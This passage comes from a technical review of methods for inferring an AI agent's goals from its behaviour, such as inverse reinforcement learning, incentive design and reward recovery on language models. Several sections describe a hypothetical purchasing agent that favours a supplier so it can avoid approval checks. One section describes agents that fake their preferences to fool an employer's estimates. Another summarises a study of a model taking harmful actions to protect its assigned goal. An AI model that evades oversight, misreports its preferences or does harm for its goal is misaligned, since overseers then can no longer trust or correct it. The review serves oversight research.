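Precision can also change with settings that have nothing to do with the goal. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) estimated the precision of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on gambles with urns. He varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He found support for an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task, and could not settle the other two. He also warns against comparing precision between tasks that have different ranges of outcomes. A β measured on one set of choices may therefore be a poor guide to another, unless the company has checked that it carries over.

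### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated a model's goals and its mistakes at the same time and then tested whether the estimates carried over to other tasks. Their Preference-Behavior Model, published in October 2026, assumes that a language model playing a game with a partner assigns each outcome the value

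U = (1/10) · {θm · [(1 − θa) · X + θa · Y] − θeq · |X − Y| + θenv · E}

X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental score that never adds to anyone's earnings. θm is the weight on money, and θa is the share of that weight that goes to the partner. θeq is the weight against inequality (a negative value favors inequality), and θenv is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of θm, θeq and θenv must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all three and halving the precision would leave every choice the same.

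Five more numbers describe how the model turns these values into choices:

- β is the precision of Boltzmann choice.
- δ is the discount factor for later rounds.
- ω is the probability that the model looks only at the current round.
- b is its tendency to repeat its previous action, or to switch if negative.
- ε is the probability of a lapse, in which it picks an action at random.

The probability of an action is then

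P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_full(a) + ω · P_one(a)] + ε / (number of actions)

P_full is the Boltzmann probability if the model plans to the end of the game, and P_one is the probability if it considers only one round. Both include the tendency to repeat.

Abels and colleagues fitted these numbers together with Bayesian inference. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to its partner, plan badly, or discount the future. The fit leaves all three explanations open to the extent that the data do. The starting probabilities favor agents that plan well and choose precisely. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this preference and the requirement that β be at least zero are normative assumptions.

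The models played three games of one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10:

- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. A contributed token returns less than one token to the player who gives it but more than one to the pair, and it can help or harm the environment.
- In the collective-risk game, the number is again a contribution. If the two contributions together fall short of a threshold, both players may lose part of what they kept.
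- In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort the player puts into drawing on a shared resource. Crowding lowers the return, and heavy use can make the resource collapse.

The partner was a script, and the prompt disclosed its rule. The models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played 500 scenarios of each game, including 100 that they played ten times each to show how much their choices varied. Prompts gave the models 24 personas. Of these, 23 had different priorities, such as caring only about their own money or only about the environment, which gave the researchers a target to compare with the estimates. The other persona had no priorities, and a control group had no persona.

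The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations to the target weights of 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. Finer differences were harder to recover. Personas with target weights of one third and one half on money got nearly the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. The persona that cared only about the environment got an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

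The joint model, which estimated both preferences and planning mistakes, predicted held-out scenarios better than a model that assumed nearly perfect planning and estimated only preferences. It also did better than a model that took the preferences from the persona instructions and estimated only mistakes. So some of the departures from the instructions were systematic, and the kinds of planning errors modeled did not fully account for them.

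Abels and colleagues then used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of an agent that follows its persona's instructions perfectly. The transferred model usually predicted the exact choice at least as well, but it did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game and for Muse going from the common-pool game to the public goods game. It always gave the observed choices a higher probability, but this is easy to achieve because an agent that almost never errs gives a tiny probability to any choice it doesn't favor. Parameters from the collective-risk game best predicted choices in both other games, perhaps because it shares features with each.

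The transfer moved preferences and mistakes together, so it does not show that the preferences alone carry over. But preferences fitted separately to different games correlated with each other about as strongly as with the persona instructions, and sometimes more strongly. This is encouraging for a company that can watch an agent but doesn't know its goal, because the agent's choices in one game were nearly as informative about another game as the instructions were.

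The estimates matched standard tests of preferences much less closely. Abels and colleagues gave the same models fifteen tests, ten of them established in behavioral research, in which a model might divide money with a stranger or give up tokens to retire European emission permits. In the control group, all three models weighted their own and the other person's money about equally in the tests. In every game, they gave their partner's money a weight close to zero. They also gave the environment a high weight in the tests and a much lower one in the games.

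In the last round of a game there is nothing left to plan, but the models earned more for themselves than the preferences from the tests predicted, so bad planning does not explain the gap. A company that measured its agent's priorities with such a questionnaire could be badly wrong about how the agent acts when its interests conflict with someone else's.

Abels and colleagues do not claim that their separation of preferences from mistakes is unique. Their utility function includes only four motives, so any other motive would show up as a distorted weight on one of these or as noise. They also used a single wording for each game and persona. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, so the models did not have to guess what the partner would do. If the rule were unknown, a wrong guess could be mistaken for a preference.

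### Beliefs multiply preferences

An agent acting under uncertainty chooses by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value times the probability the agent gives it. Helzner shows that this makes beliefs and preferences hard to separate, because choices depend only on the product of the two. A change in one can therefore offset a change in the other.

Suppose that on-time delivery is the only extra the purchasing agent cares about, and that β is 1. Then the value it places on an on-time order, multiplied by the difference between its estimates of B's and A's chances of delivering on time, must equal 1.405.

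| How much more often the agent believes B is on time | Value of an on-time order |
|---|---|
| 80 percentage points | 1.756 |
| 50 percentage points | 2.81 |
| 10 percentage points | 14.05 |
| −20 percentage points | −7.025 |

The agent in the last row wants its orders to arrive late and wrongly believes that B is the slower supplier. It places the same orders as an agent that wants on-time delivery and correctly believes that B is faster.

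A false belief about the bonus could even explain the agent's choices without any residual reward. If the agent believes that A's bonus is 0.595 points instead of 2, B's bonus of 1 point gives B an advantage of 0.405, and an agent that wants only its bonus gives B 60% of its orders.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Her call fits both explanations, even though the goals are opposite and so are the beliefs.

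Helzner tested how well an observer could separate an agent's beliefs, preferences and precision, using simulated agents for which he knew all three. He set the value of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and had the agents choose among options with different features. Their choices gave good estimates of their precision but little information about their beliefs or preferences, and the estimates of those two were correlated. So an observer may be able to tell how consistently an agent acts on its beliefs and preferences without being able to tell what they are. The purchasing company can't learn even the agent's consistency from its records, because the agent faces the same two options every week.

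One way to separate an agent's preferences from its beliefs is to add choices in which the agent knows the probabilities, such as lotteries with stated odds. These choices depend on the agent's preferences and not on its own beliefs, so in principle they settle the preferences. Helzner proved this, but in his simulations, adding such choices while keeping the total number the same shrank the range of uncertainty about preferences by less than 1%. Ordinary checks on the statistical model missed the problem because they test one number at a time, and each number passed. An observer who relied on these checks could report separate estimates of an agent's beliefs and goals without noticing that the data barely distinguished between the two.

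### Asking a model what it believes

The company could also ask the agent for its beliefs and infer only its preferences from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026). They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, which were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children.

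For each patient, a model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Yamin and colleagues then fitted losses for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral to these decisions. If p is the stated probability, diagnosing the condition has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss for a false alarm, and ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss for a missed case. They used Boltzmann choice with fixed noise, so only the ratios between the losses are meaningful.

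We need the model's stated probability to infer how it weighs errors. Suppose a model starts diagnosing a condition when the evidence reaches a certain strength. If it believes the chance of the condition is 20% at that point, we can infer that it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it believes the chance is 50%, we can infer that it treats them as equally bad.

Yamin and colleagues checked how often the model's decisions had the lowest expected cost given its stated probabilities, using both the fitted costs and the costs the model reported when asked. They also repeated the decisions with the model's stated probability in the prompt and refitted the costs.

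| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, generally overstating how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with what their decisions implied. Asking about a specific patient helped little, raising Llama's figure to 60% and lowering DeepSeek's to 32%. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, because they are tested on the same decisions used to fit them. Some of those decisions are also easy to match. In some settings a model almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring explains that whatever the model believes.

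The last column is evidence that stated beliefs and actions diverge. The added information was the probability the model itself had given in answer to an earlier question, so a model that already acted on that probability should not have changed its decisions. But the models became more decisive, and their decisions fitted their stated probabilities better. Apparently they had not used those probabilities in their original decisions, or not in the same way.

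Yamin and colleagues also describe a test, from an earlier paper of theirs, for whether a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same probability, 30%, but diagnoses the condition in one group and rules it out in the other. If the condition turns out to be more common in the first group, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probability left out. The simple question they used for their main results did well on this test, and better than prompts that also gave the model a set of costs.

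Random errors in the stated probabilities made little difference. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10%, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. Systematic errors would be more serious. For example, a purchasing agent with a private reason to favor B might not answer honestly when the company asks how reliable B is.

The company could instead tell the agent the true figures, to remove its beliefs from the problem. Yamin and colleagues also tried this, giving the models the correct probabilities. If this had changed only the models' beliefs, the researchers could have predicted the improvement by putting the correct probabilities into the old cost function. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, which rose to 0.75 when they refitted the costs after the change. Models that received a probability acted as if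 deferring had become more costly, although the prompt didn't mention costs. Telling an agent the facts may therefore also change the preferences its choices reveal, in which case the company would be measuring a slightly different agent from the one it set out to understand.

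## Does changing the incentives narrow the set of goals?

Besides watching its agent, a company can raise a bonus, change what an order leads to, or put different suppliers on the list. If the agent's goal stays the same, that goal has to explain its choices both before and after the change, and many goals that fit the old records will not fit the new records.

### Changing only the bonus

The purchasing agent bought from B in 60% of weeks when the bonus was 2 points for A and 1 for B. That rate fits either a careless agent with a strong preference for B or a precise agent with a weak one. Suppose the company raises the bonus for A to 3 points and changes nothing else.

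| β | Extra reward for B | B's share when A pays 2 | B's share when A pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.811 | 60% | 48% |
| 1 | 1.405 | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 1.081 | 60% | 1% |
| −0.405 | 0 | 60% | 69% |

Under Boltzmann choice, each point added to A's bonus lowers the log odds of buying from B by β. If one added point reduces B's share from 60% to 36%, the log odds fall by 1, so β is 1 and the extras are worth 1.405 points. The last row is the perverse agent, which wants only its bonus but tends to choose against its own interest. It buys more from B when A pays more, so the direction of the change is enough to identify it.

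This narrowing assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann formula with the same β at both bonuses. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because for any goal, some planner would produce the observed behavior at every bonus.

The company also can't learn from a new bonus whether the agent likes ordering from B or likes the weeks without approval checks that follow. Cao and colleagues proved that two goals that fit the old records differ only by potential shaping, Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]. The new bonus adds the same known amount to both goals, so they still differ by the same shaping term and lead to the same choices. With A's bonus at 3, an agent with either goal would buy from B in 36% of weeks, and the two agents' choices would also match at any other bonus the company tried.

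### Changing what an order leads to

To separate the two goals, the company has to break the link between the order and the unchecked week. If it tosses a coin to decide which weeks have approval checks, each mixture of the two goals would produce a different share for B, so the company can infer the mixture from the new share. A share of 60% means the agent's only motive is that it likes ordering from B, and 27% means its only motive is getting unchecked weeks.

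Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider an agent with the same reward in two environments that have the same states and actions but differ in where the actions lead, or in the discount factor. They call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ · E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Here γ and E belong to the first environment, and γ̃ and Ẽ to the second. The left side is a change to the reward that would leave no trace in the agent's behavior in the first environment, and the right side is one that would leave no trace in the second. The condition therefore says that only a constant added to every reward can escape notice in both.

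When the condition holds, either only one reward, up to a constant, explains both of the agent's policies, or none does. The coin toss meets the condition because, once the coin decides, the right side is the same for both suppliers. The left side must then be the same too, which requires w to have the same value in checked and unchecked weeks. With 100 states and 5 actions, the condition involves 500 equations in 200 unknowns, so it usually holds if the agent's actions have varied enough effects.

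The theorem takes β as known, and no change of this kind would reveal it, because doubling the agent's total reward and halving β leaves its choices the same in every environment. So the company needs to change the bonus to learn how precise the agent is, and change the consequences of an order to learn whether the agent wants the order or its result.

The two policies need not come from the same agent, as long as both agents have the same reward. Paul Rolland and colleagues studied this case in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in inverse reinforcement learning* (2022). According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), they found that as few as two environments can be enough if they differ sufficiently and the observer knows the policy in each. A company could therefore run copies of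 its agent side by side under different rules.

Meeting the condition is not enough in practice if the environments are almost alike. Suppose the company keeps the link between B and unchecked weeks, but an order now determines the checks two weeks later instead of one. The unchecked week is then worth 1.561 × 0.81 = 1.264 points at the time of ordering, and an agent that wants unchecked weeks buys from B 57% of the time. The company would need about 1,600 orders to tell 57% from 60% reliably, but only about 16 to tell 27% from 60% with the coin toss. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

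A deadline can narrow the set of goals as a second environment can. In the last week of a job, an order from B can't bring the agent another unchecked week, so an agent that wants such weeks will buy from B only 27% of the time, while one that likes the order itself will stay at 60%. Cao and colleagues show that for tasks of fixed length, behavior in a single environment can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward for how the task ends, the agent could be in any of the states at some common step, and different series of actions lead to sufficiently different mixes of states. In the purchasing example, a job of only two weeks meets the last two conditions. The agent also has to know when the job ends.

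### Four comparisons for four features

The company can't learn from either kind of change which of B's features the agent cares about. The original records show only that the weights of speed, skipping approval, the shared vendor and incumbency add up to 1.405. To separate the weights, the company needs suppliers that have some of these features but not others.

The company could test one feature at a time, but a better design uses every feature in every comparison. The company offers the agent two suppliers with equal bonuses and divides the features between them. The first comparison is the original choice between B and A, corrected for the difference in bonus.

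| Features of one supplier | Features of the other | Share for the first supplier | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | None | 60% (with 1 point less bonus) | speed + approval + vendor + incumbent = 1.405 |
| Speed, approval | Vendor, incumbent | 77% | speed + approval − vendor − incumbent = 1.208 |
| Speed, vendor | Approval, incumbent | 27% | speed − approval + vendor − incumbent = −0.995 |
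| Speed, incumbent | Approval, vendor | 31% | speed − approval − vendor + incumbent = −0.800 |

Adding all four results and dividing by 4 gives the weight of speed, because the other features cancel. Changing the signs of some results before adding them gives the other weights. With these shares, the weights are 0.20 for speed, 1.10 for skipping approval, 0 for the vendor and 0.10 for incumbency, so the agent mostly wants to skip approvals.

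The design works because the four comparisons are linearly independent, so nobody could work out one result from the other three. With 400 choices per comparison, the company would know each weight to within about 0.11. Testing the features separately with the same number of choices would give each weight to within about 0.2.

Suppose, though, that B is fast because its orders skip approval. Every supplier that skips approval would then be fast too, and the company couldn't offer the last two comparisons. It would learn that speed and skipping approval are together worth 1.30 points, and testing more suppliers of the same kind would only make its estimate of that total more precise. The company would have to separate the two features itself, for instance by delaying B's deliveries by a few days.

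The calculation also assumes that the weights add up. An agent might care about speed only when an order needs approval, because approvals already make it late. If every combination of features could have its own effect, there would be 15 unknowns and the company would need 15 comparisons. The company can test the assumption with one extra comparison. If the weights add up, the agent should choose a supplier with speed and no approval step over one with none of the features 79% of the time. If the share is very different, the weights don't add up, or the agent's goal has changed since the earlier tests.

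### Choosing the next environment

Amin and Singh asked how few experiments would be enough if the experimenter could decide exactly where every action leads. Their agent never makes mistakes, and its reward depends only on the state it is in. The method has two stages:

1. Find the states the agent likes most and least. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each experiment eliminates half of the candidates.
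2. Place every other state between these two. Let the agent choose between staying in the state and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst otherwise. Adjust the probability, halving the remaining range each time, until the agent is almost indifferent.

An agent that is indifferent at a probability of 70% values the state 70% of the way from the worst state to the best. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1% of that range, the method takes about 21 experiments, 14 in the first stage and 7 in the second. Doubling the number of states adds only two experiments. The reward's units remain unknown, so a company still couldn't subtract a bonus from it.

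Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter with a limited choice of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 points to the agent, five were worth 1 point, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. If the agent takes the shortest path to the 10-point square, the experimenter can't tell whether it also values a square on the way without a maze that forces a trade-off between the two.

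Villin and colleagues developed a version for agents that choose with some randomness. The observer has a list of possible environments and wants to learn the reward from as few demonstrations as possible. The observer first collects demonstrations in every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. They then calculate how sensitive the agent's behavior in each environment would be to each part of the reward, and pick the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still poorly estimated. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the agent's choices are (β).

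After the first phase, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. But if no environment on the list reveals some part of the reward, a permanent error may remain when the observer applies the result elsewhere. For example, careful choice among suppliers can't separate the shared vendor from incumbency if every supplier has both or neither.

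In one test, the list had 100 random mazes with three goals each. A variant of the method that skipped the first phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. It often picked mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. The agent wandered at random there, which showed that it was indifferent between all the squares it could reach. A company could learn something similar by giving its agent a job that offers none of B's features and checking whether it still departs from the baseline. Choosing between environments brought no advantage when they all revealed the same things about the reward. All the tests used small simulated worlds, and the mazes had at most 49 states.

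### Learning from payments on the job

These methods assume the experiment is separate from the work. An employer may prefer to learn while the agent does its job, but then every unusual bonus either overpays the agent or gets it to do the wrong thing.

*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies an employer that offers a payment for each action in every round and sees only which action the agent takes. The agent has a private reward for each action and always takes the action with the highest sum of private reward and payment. Each choice therefore tells the employer that the chosen action's sum is at least as high as any other action's. The estimator is any set of private rewards consistent with every choice so far, with one action's reward fixed at 0 because only differences between rewards affect choices. The same reasoning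 put B's extras between 1 and 3 points, but this method handles many actions and many rounds.

Dogan and colleagues prove that random payments will eventually expose any wrong estimate, as long as the range of payments is wide enough to outweigh the agent's preferences. The chance that one random offer contradicts a wrong estimate is at least proportional to the square of the error, so large errors are found faster than small ones. Suppose a perfect agent values B's extras at 1.405 points, and the company sets A's lead in bonus at random between 0 and 4 points. After 100 offers, the company would typically have narrowed the value to a range about 0.08 points wide. Setting each offer at the midpoint of the remaining range would give similar precision in six offers, but a single mistake by the agent would permanently exclude the true value.

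Their algorithm balances learning against cost as follows:

1. Offer the largest possible payment for each action in turn, so that the agent takes each one once.
2. In round t, with a probability proportional to 1/t, offer random payments.
3. Otherwise, work out which action is worth most to the employer after payment. Offer the smallest payment that should be enough to get it, plus a safety margin that shrinks as the estimate improves.

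At the lowest rate of random offers that the algorithm allows, about 25 of the first 1,000 rounds are random. The total loss over T rounds, compared with an employer that knew the agent's private rewards from the start, grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average loss per round goes to zero.

If an agent makes mistakes, its choices can imply inequalities that contradict one another. A companion paper, *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023), covers an agent that is still learning what it likes. The paper's estimator allows some violations and picks the private rewards that minimize the total violation. The guarantee requires a limit on how often the agent chooses wrongly, so the estimator probably works better for an agent whose mistakes become rarer over time than for one that splits its orders 60 to 40 forever.

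The company learns more from each response if the agent decides how much to do, rather than which option to take. Suppose an agent does 4 hours of documentation when the reward is 2 points an hour, and 6 hours when it is 3 points. It stops when the reward for another hour no longer outweighs the effort, so to the agent, the effort of the fourth hour was equivalent to 2 points and that of the sixth to 3. If it works the maximum of 10 hours at 6 points an hour, the company learns only that the effort of the tenth hour was equivalent to at most 6 points.

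Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, use responses of this kind to estimate the private costs of several agents whose choices affect one another. They fit the costs by least squares and ignore responses at the limit. Their algorithm tracks how much information it has collected and tries random payments only when that amount is below a threshold that rises over time. At their preferred setting, the number of random rounds grows in proportion to √t · log t. An employer that ran the scheme for 100 times as long, a million rounds instead of 10,000, would have only about 15 times as many random rounds.

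They also deal with costs that fluctuate from round to round. An agent works more when its cost is low, so its response is correlated with the error, and ordinary least squares gives a biased answer however long the record is. They correct this by offering the same payment three times. Because the fluctuations are independent, combining two of the responses removes the bias. The third shows whether the responses are far enough from the limits to use.

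### Agents that hide what they want

These estimators assume that the agent responds to each payment according to its real preferences. An agent that knows the employer is learning from its behavior may do better by pretending to have different preferences. Dogan and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth 0, 4 and 3 points to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the employer. Both prefer the second action, so an employer that knew the agent's preferences would pay nothing. But the agent can behave from the beginning as if the third action were worth 9.5 points. The employer then has to pay 5.5 points to get the second action, which leaves it with 2.5 of its 8 points and gives the agent 9.5 instead of 4.

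The agent's choices are all consistent with one fixed set of rewards, so no test of consistency would reveal that it is pretending. Dogan and colleagues conclude that the employer can't prevent this when it sees only the agent's choices. They doubt that most agents know enough about the employer's interests to gain the maximum from pretending. Pretending also sometimes requires the agent to take an action that it likes less than it claims. In their example, this happens only when the employer makes unusual offers, so the agent has to do it less often if the employer rarely experiments.

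A purchasing agent that wants to keep avoiding approvals has a similar motive to choose as if it cared only about speed. In the four comparisons, it could swap the two weights, and the company would find a neat solution with 1.10 points for speed.

### Weighing assigned goals against harms

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) is the closest test of these ideas on a language model. It used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model from Alibaba. In each trial, the model could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. A model that cared only about that goal would always do the harm, so every refusal is part of the residual.

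Jaipersaud and Creager combined 14 goals with 18 harms into 252 conflicts, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. They first asked the model which goals would be worse to lose and which harms were more severe, and turned the answers into one score for each goal and each harm. None of these questions compared a goal with a harm. They then presented each conflict as a choice between two options and measured the log-odds that the model would choose the harmful one.

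The effects of the goal and the harm roughly add up on the logarithmic scale, as they would for a Boltzmann chooser with a weight on each, and the four-feature design relies on this assumption. A formula that adds a multiple of the goal's score and subtracts a multiple of the harm's score explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for the goal scores alone and 30% for the harm scores alone. The formula did nearly as well on goals or harms that never appeared in the fitting. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised the variation explained only from 56% to 59%.

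The figure rose to 81%, however, when Jaipersaud and Creager estimated a separate effect for each goal and harm directly from the conflicts instead of using the scores. The model's judgments of a goal's importance in comparisons were therefore an imperfect guide to how much harm it would accept to keep that goal.

The model's one-word choice predicted what it would do immediately afterwards. When the researchers inserted the harmful answer into the transcript and asked the model to act, it called the harmful tool 98% of the time, compared with 3% after an inserted refusal.

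The way the conflict was presented mattered much more. For 94 of the conflicts, the researchers added a fictional story and varied how the model had to respond:

| Presentation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Story, one-word answer | 38% |
| Story, free text | 48% |
| Story, tool call | 74% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option stated | 45% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option left to infer | 25% |
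| Simulated mailbox, facts to find as well | 3% |

The low figure in the last row is weak evidence about the model's reluctance to do harm, because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused to do it.

Adding the story reduced the odds of a harmful answer by a roughly constant factor. A conflict that was evenly balanced in the short version would have odds of more than 1,800 to 1 against harm in the story. But the ranking of the conflicts stayed broadly the same, with a correlation of 0.69. A company that measured its agent's weights with short test questions might therefore learn roughly which considerations matter most, but be far off about how often the agent would act on them at work. The evidence comes from one model with goals the researchers had assigned, so it doesn't show that the method can find a goal nobody assigned.

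### Trials, drifting goals and ignored bonuses

The number of trials grows quickly with the number of features. The four-feature design takes 1,600 choices at 400 per comparison. With ten features, the company would need ten comparisons, or 55 if any two features could interact. In a realistic setting, many trials also produce no usable choice. If 84% of runs end unresolved, as in the hardest mailbox, 1,880 runs yield about 300 decisions. The company can save trials by adjusting the bonuses until the agent is close to indifferent, because a choice the agent makes half the time gives about 25 times as much information about the strength of its preference as one it makes 99% of the time.

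Testing the agent in more environments doesn't help if its goal changes between them. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 unknown rewards, and each environment provides 400 equations. If the goal is the same in two environments, there are 800 equations for the 500 unknowns. If the goal differs, there are 1,000 unknowns, and the company learns no more about either goal than it would from one environment. The goal-harm experiment suggests that a language model's preferences may depend on the story it is in. The company should therefore repeat some comparisons at the start and end of its tests and check that the results agree.

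A bonus may also have no effect on the agent's behavior. If the company raises A's bonus and B's share stays at 60%, the fitted β goes toward zero and the fitted extra reward for B grows without limit, but the agent may just never have learned to act on such numbers. Zhou and Ackerman's models did not write better when a sponsor promised to fund an outcome they had ranked highly, so a promise in a prompt may not work as an incentive.

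The company could train the agent to respond to the new bonus, but training can change the agent's goal, and then the equations from before and after would describe different agents. It may be better to use a deterrent that the agent already responds to. The models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid the longer version of a tedious job, so the company could attach extra tedious work to orders from B and see how much the agent accepts before it switches to A. That would measure the value of B's extras in units of work rather than bonus points, so the company would still have to find out how much work a bonus point is worth to the agent before subtracting the bonus.

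## How well has reward recovery worked on language models?

A company that estimates its purchasing agent's goal has nothing to check the estimate against. Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models can check theirs because they choose the reward used in training. They train a model on that reward, infer a reward from the model's replies alone, and compare the two.

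Most of them use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A *reward model*, a program that scores replies roughly as people would, takes the place of human judges. Training makes the language model more likely to write replies that score well, and usually penalizes it for moving away from the original model. The observer then compares the model's replies to the same prompts before and after training, and looks for a scoring rule that explains the difference.

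The known reward in these experiments corresponds to the bonus, so they test whether IRL can recover an incentive, not whether it can find a private goal. The tests still matter to the company, because a method that can't recover a reward known to have shaped a model's behavior is unlikely to find a goal that nobody gave the model.

### Several rewards with the same accuracy

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt, now mostly of historical interest, in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used two versions of the open model Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both small even then. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward, scoring less toxic text higher.

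The researchers inferred a reward by looking for weights on the model's internal representation of a text that would score harmless text above toxic text by a wide margin, with a heavier penalty for getting the order wrong. The inferred rewards sorted 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The training sentences came from a public collection of comments labeled for toxicity, so the task was close to training a toxicity classifier.

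They also retrained the original models on the inferred rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the inferred one. The two rewards also gave similar results for the larger model, but this is weak evidence because even the true reward only lowered the probability from 23.7% to 22.2%.

Joselowitz and colleagues ran 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model and got 60 different rewards. Eight of these classified toxic text about equally well but scored the same sentences differently. Some gave toxic sentences heavy penalties, while others mainly gave harmless ones higher scores. The true reward was a single classifier, so this variety reflects what the data left undetermined, not differences between people. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless regard it as a strength, since each reward may reflect a different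 human preference and a developer could pick the most suitable. Some of the variety may also make no difference to behavior, just as a penalty on A and an equal bonus for B lead to the same orders.

In October 2025, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on the hardest examples. They trained four small models, of 135 to 410 million parameters, against a toxicity classifier. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of replies, one from before training and one from after, and assumed that the later reply was the better one. Their *failure-aware IRL* works as follows:

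1. Fit a reward to all the pairs.
2. Flag the failures, which are the pairs where the inferred reward prefers the wrong reply or scores the two almost equally. (In another version, true toxicity labels also help to identify the failures.)
3. Add a correction to the reward, fitted only to the failures, that has to separate the two replies more sharply than the ordinary fit does.
4. Repeat, reducing the weight of the failures over time.

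The table gives two results for Pythia 410M. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good example scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. The distance measures how far the inferred scores are from the true ones after removing differences of scale and starting point. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2, and two unrelated sets of bell-shaped scores would be about 1.4 apart.

| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
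|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, with true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, maximum margin, without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum entropy, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that sorts best is further from the true reward than either ordinary method. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the smallest distance, but their figures show the opposite. The versions that came closer to the true reward had access to true toxicity labels, which a company looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

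They also prove that stricter requirements leave fewer rewards that fit, and conclude that the inferred reward can't end up further from the true one. The proof is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the stricter requirements may rule out the true reward. If both replies in a pair are harmless, their true scores are almost equal, and a method that requires a wide gap has to infer a larger difference than exists. This may be why the distances grew.

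The inferred reward was still useful. When a different small model was trained on it, about 6% of that model's output was toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. That could be enough for a developer who wants less toxic text, but an observer who wants to know what the original model's training rewarded would need more evidence.

### Measuring how much remains open

Much of the same team published *The Alignment Auditor* in the same month. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a whole distribution of rewards, which is Bayesian IRL applied to language models. Their models ranged from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B. The true reward was a toxicity classifier in the main tests and a reward model for helpfulness in another. The audit has three stages:

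1. *Infer a distribution.* The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses to represent a text. The observer starts by assuming that every weight is probably near zero. For each pair of replies, the probability that the trained model's reply is the better one rises with its lead in reward, by the same formula as Boltzmann choice between two options. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the distribution of weights after seeing the pairs.
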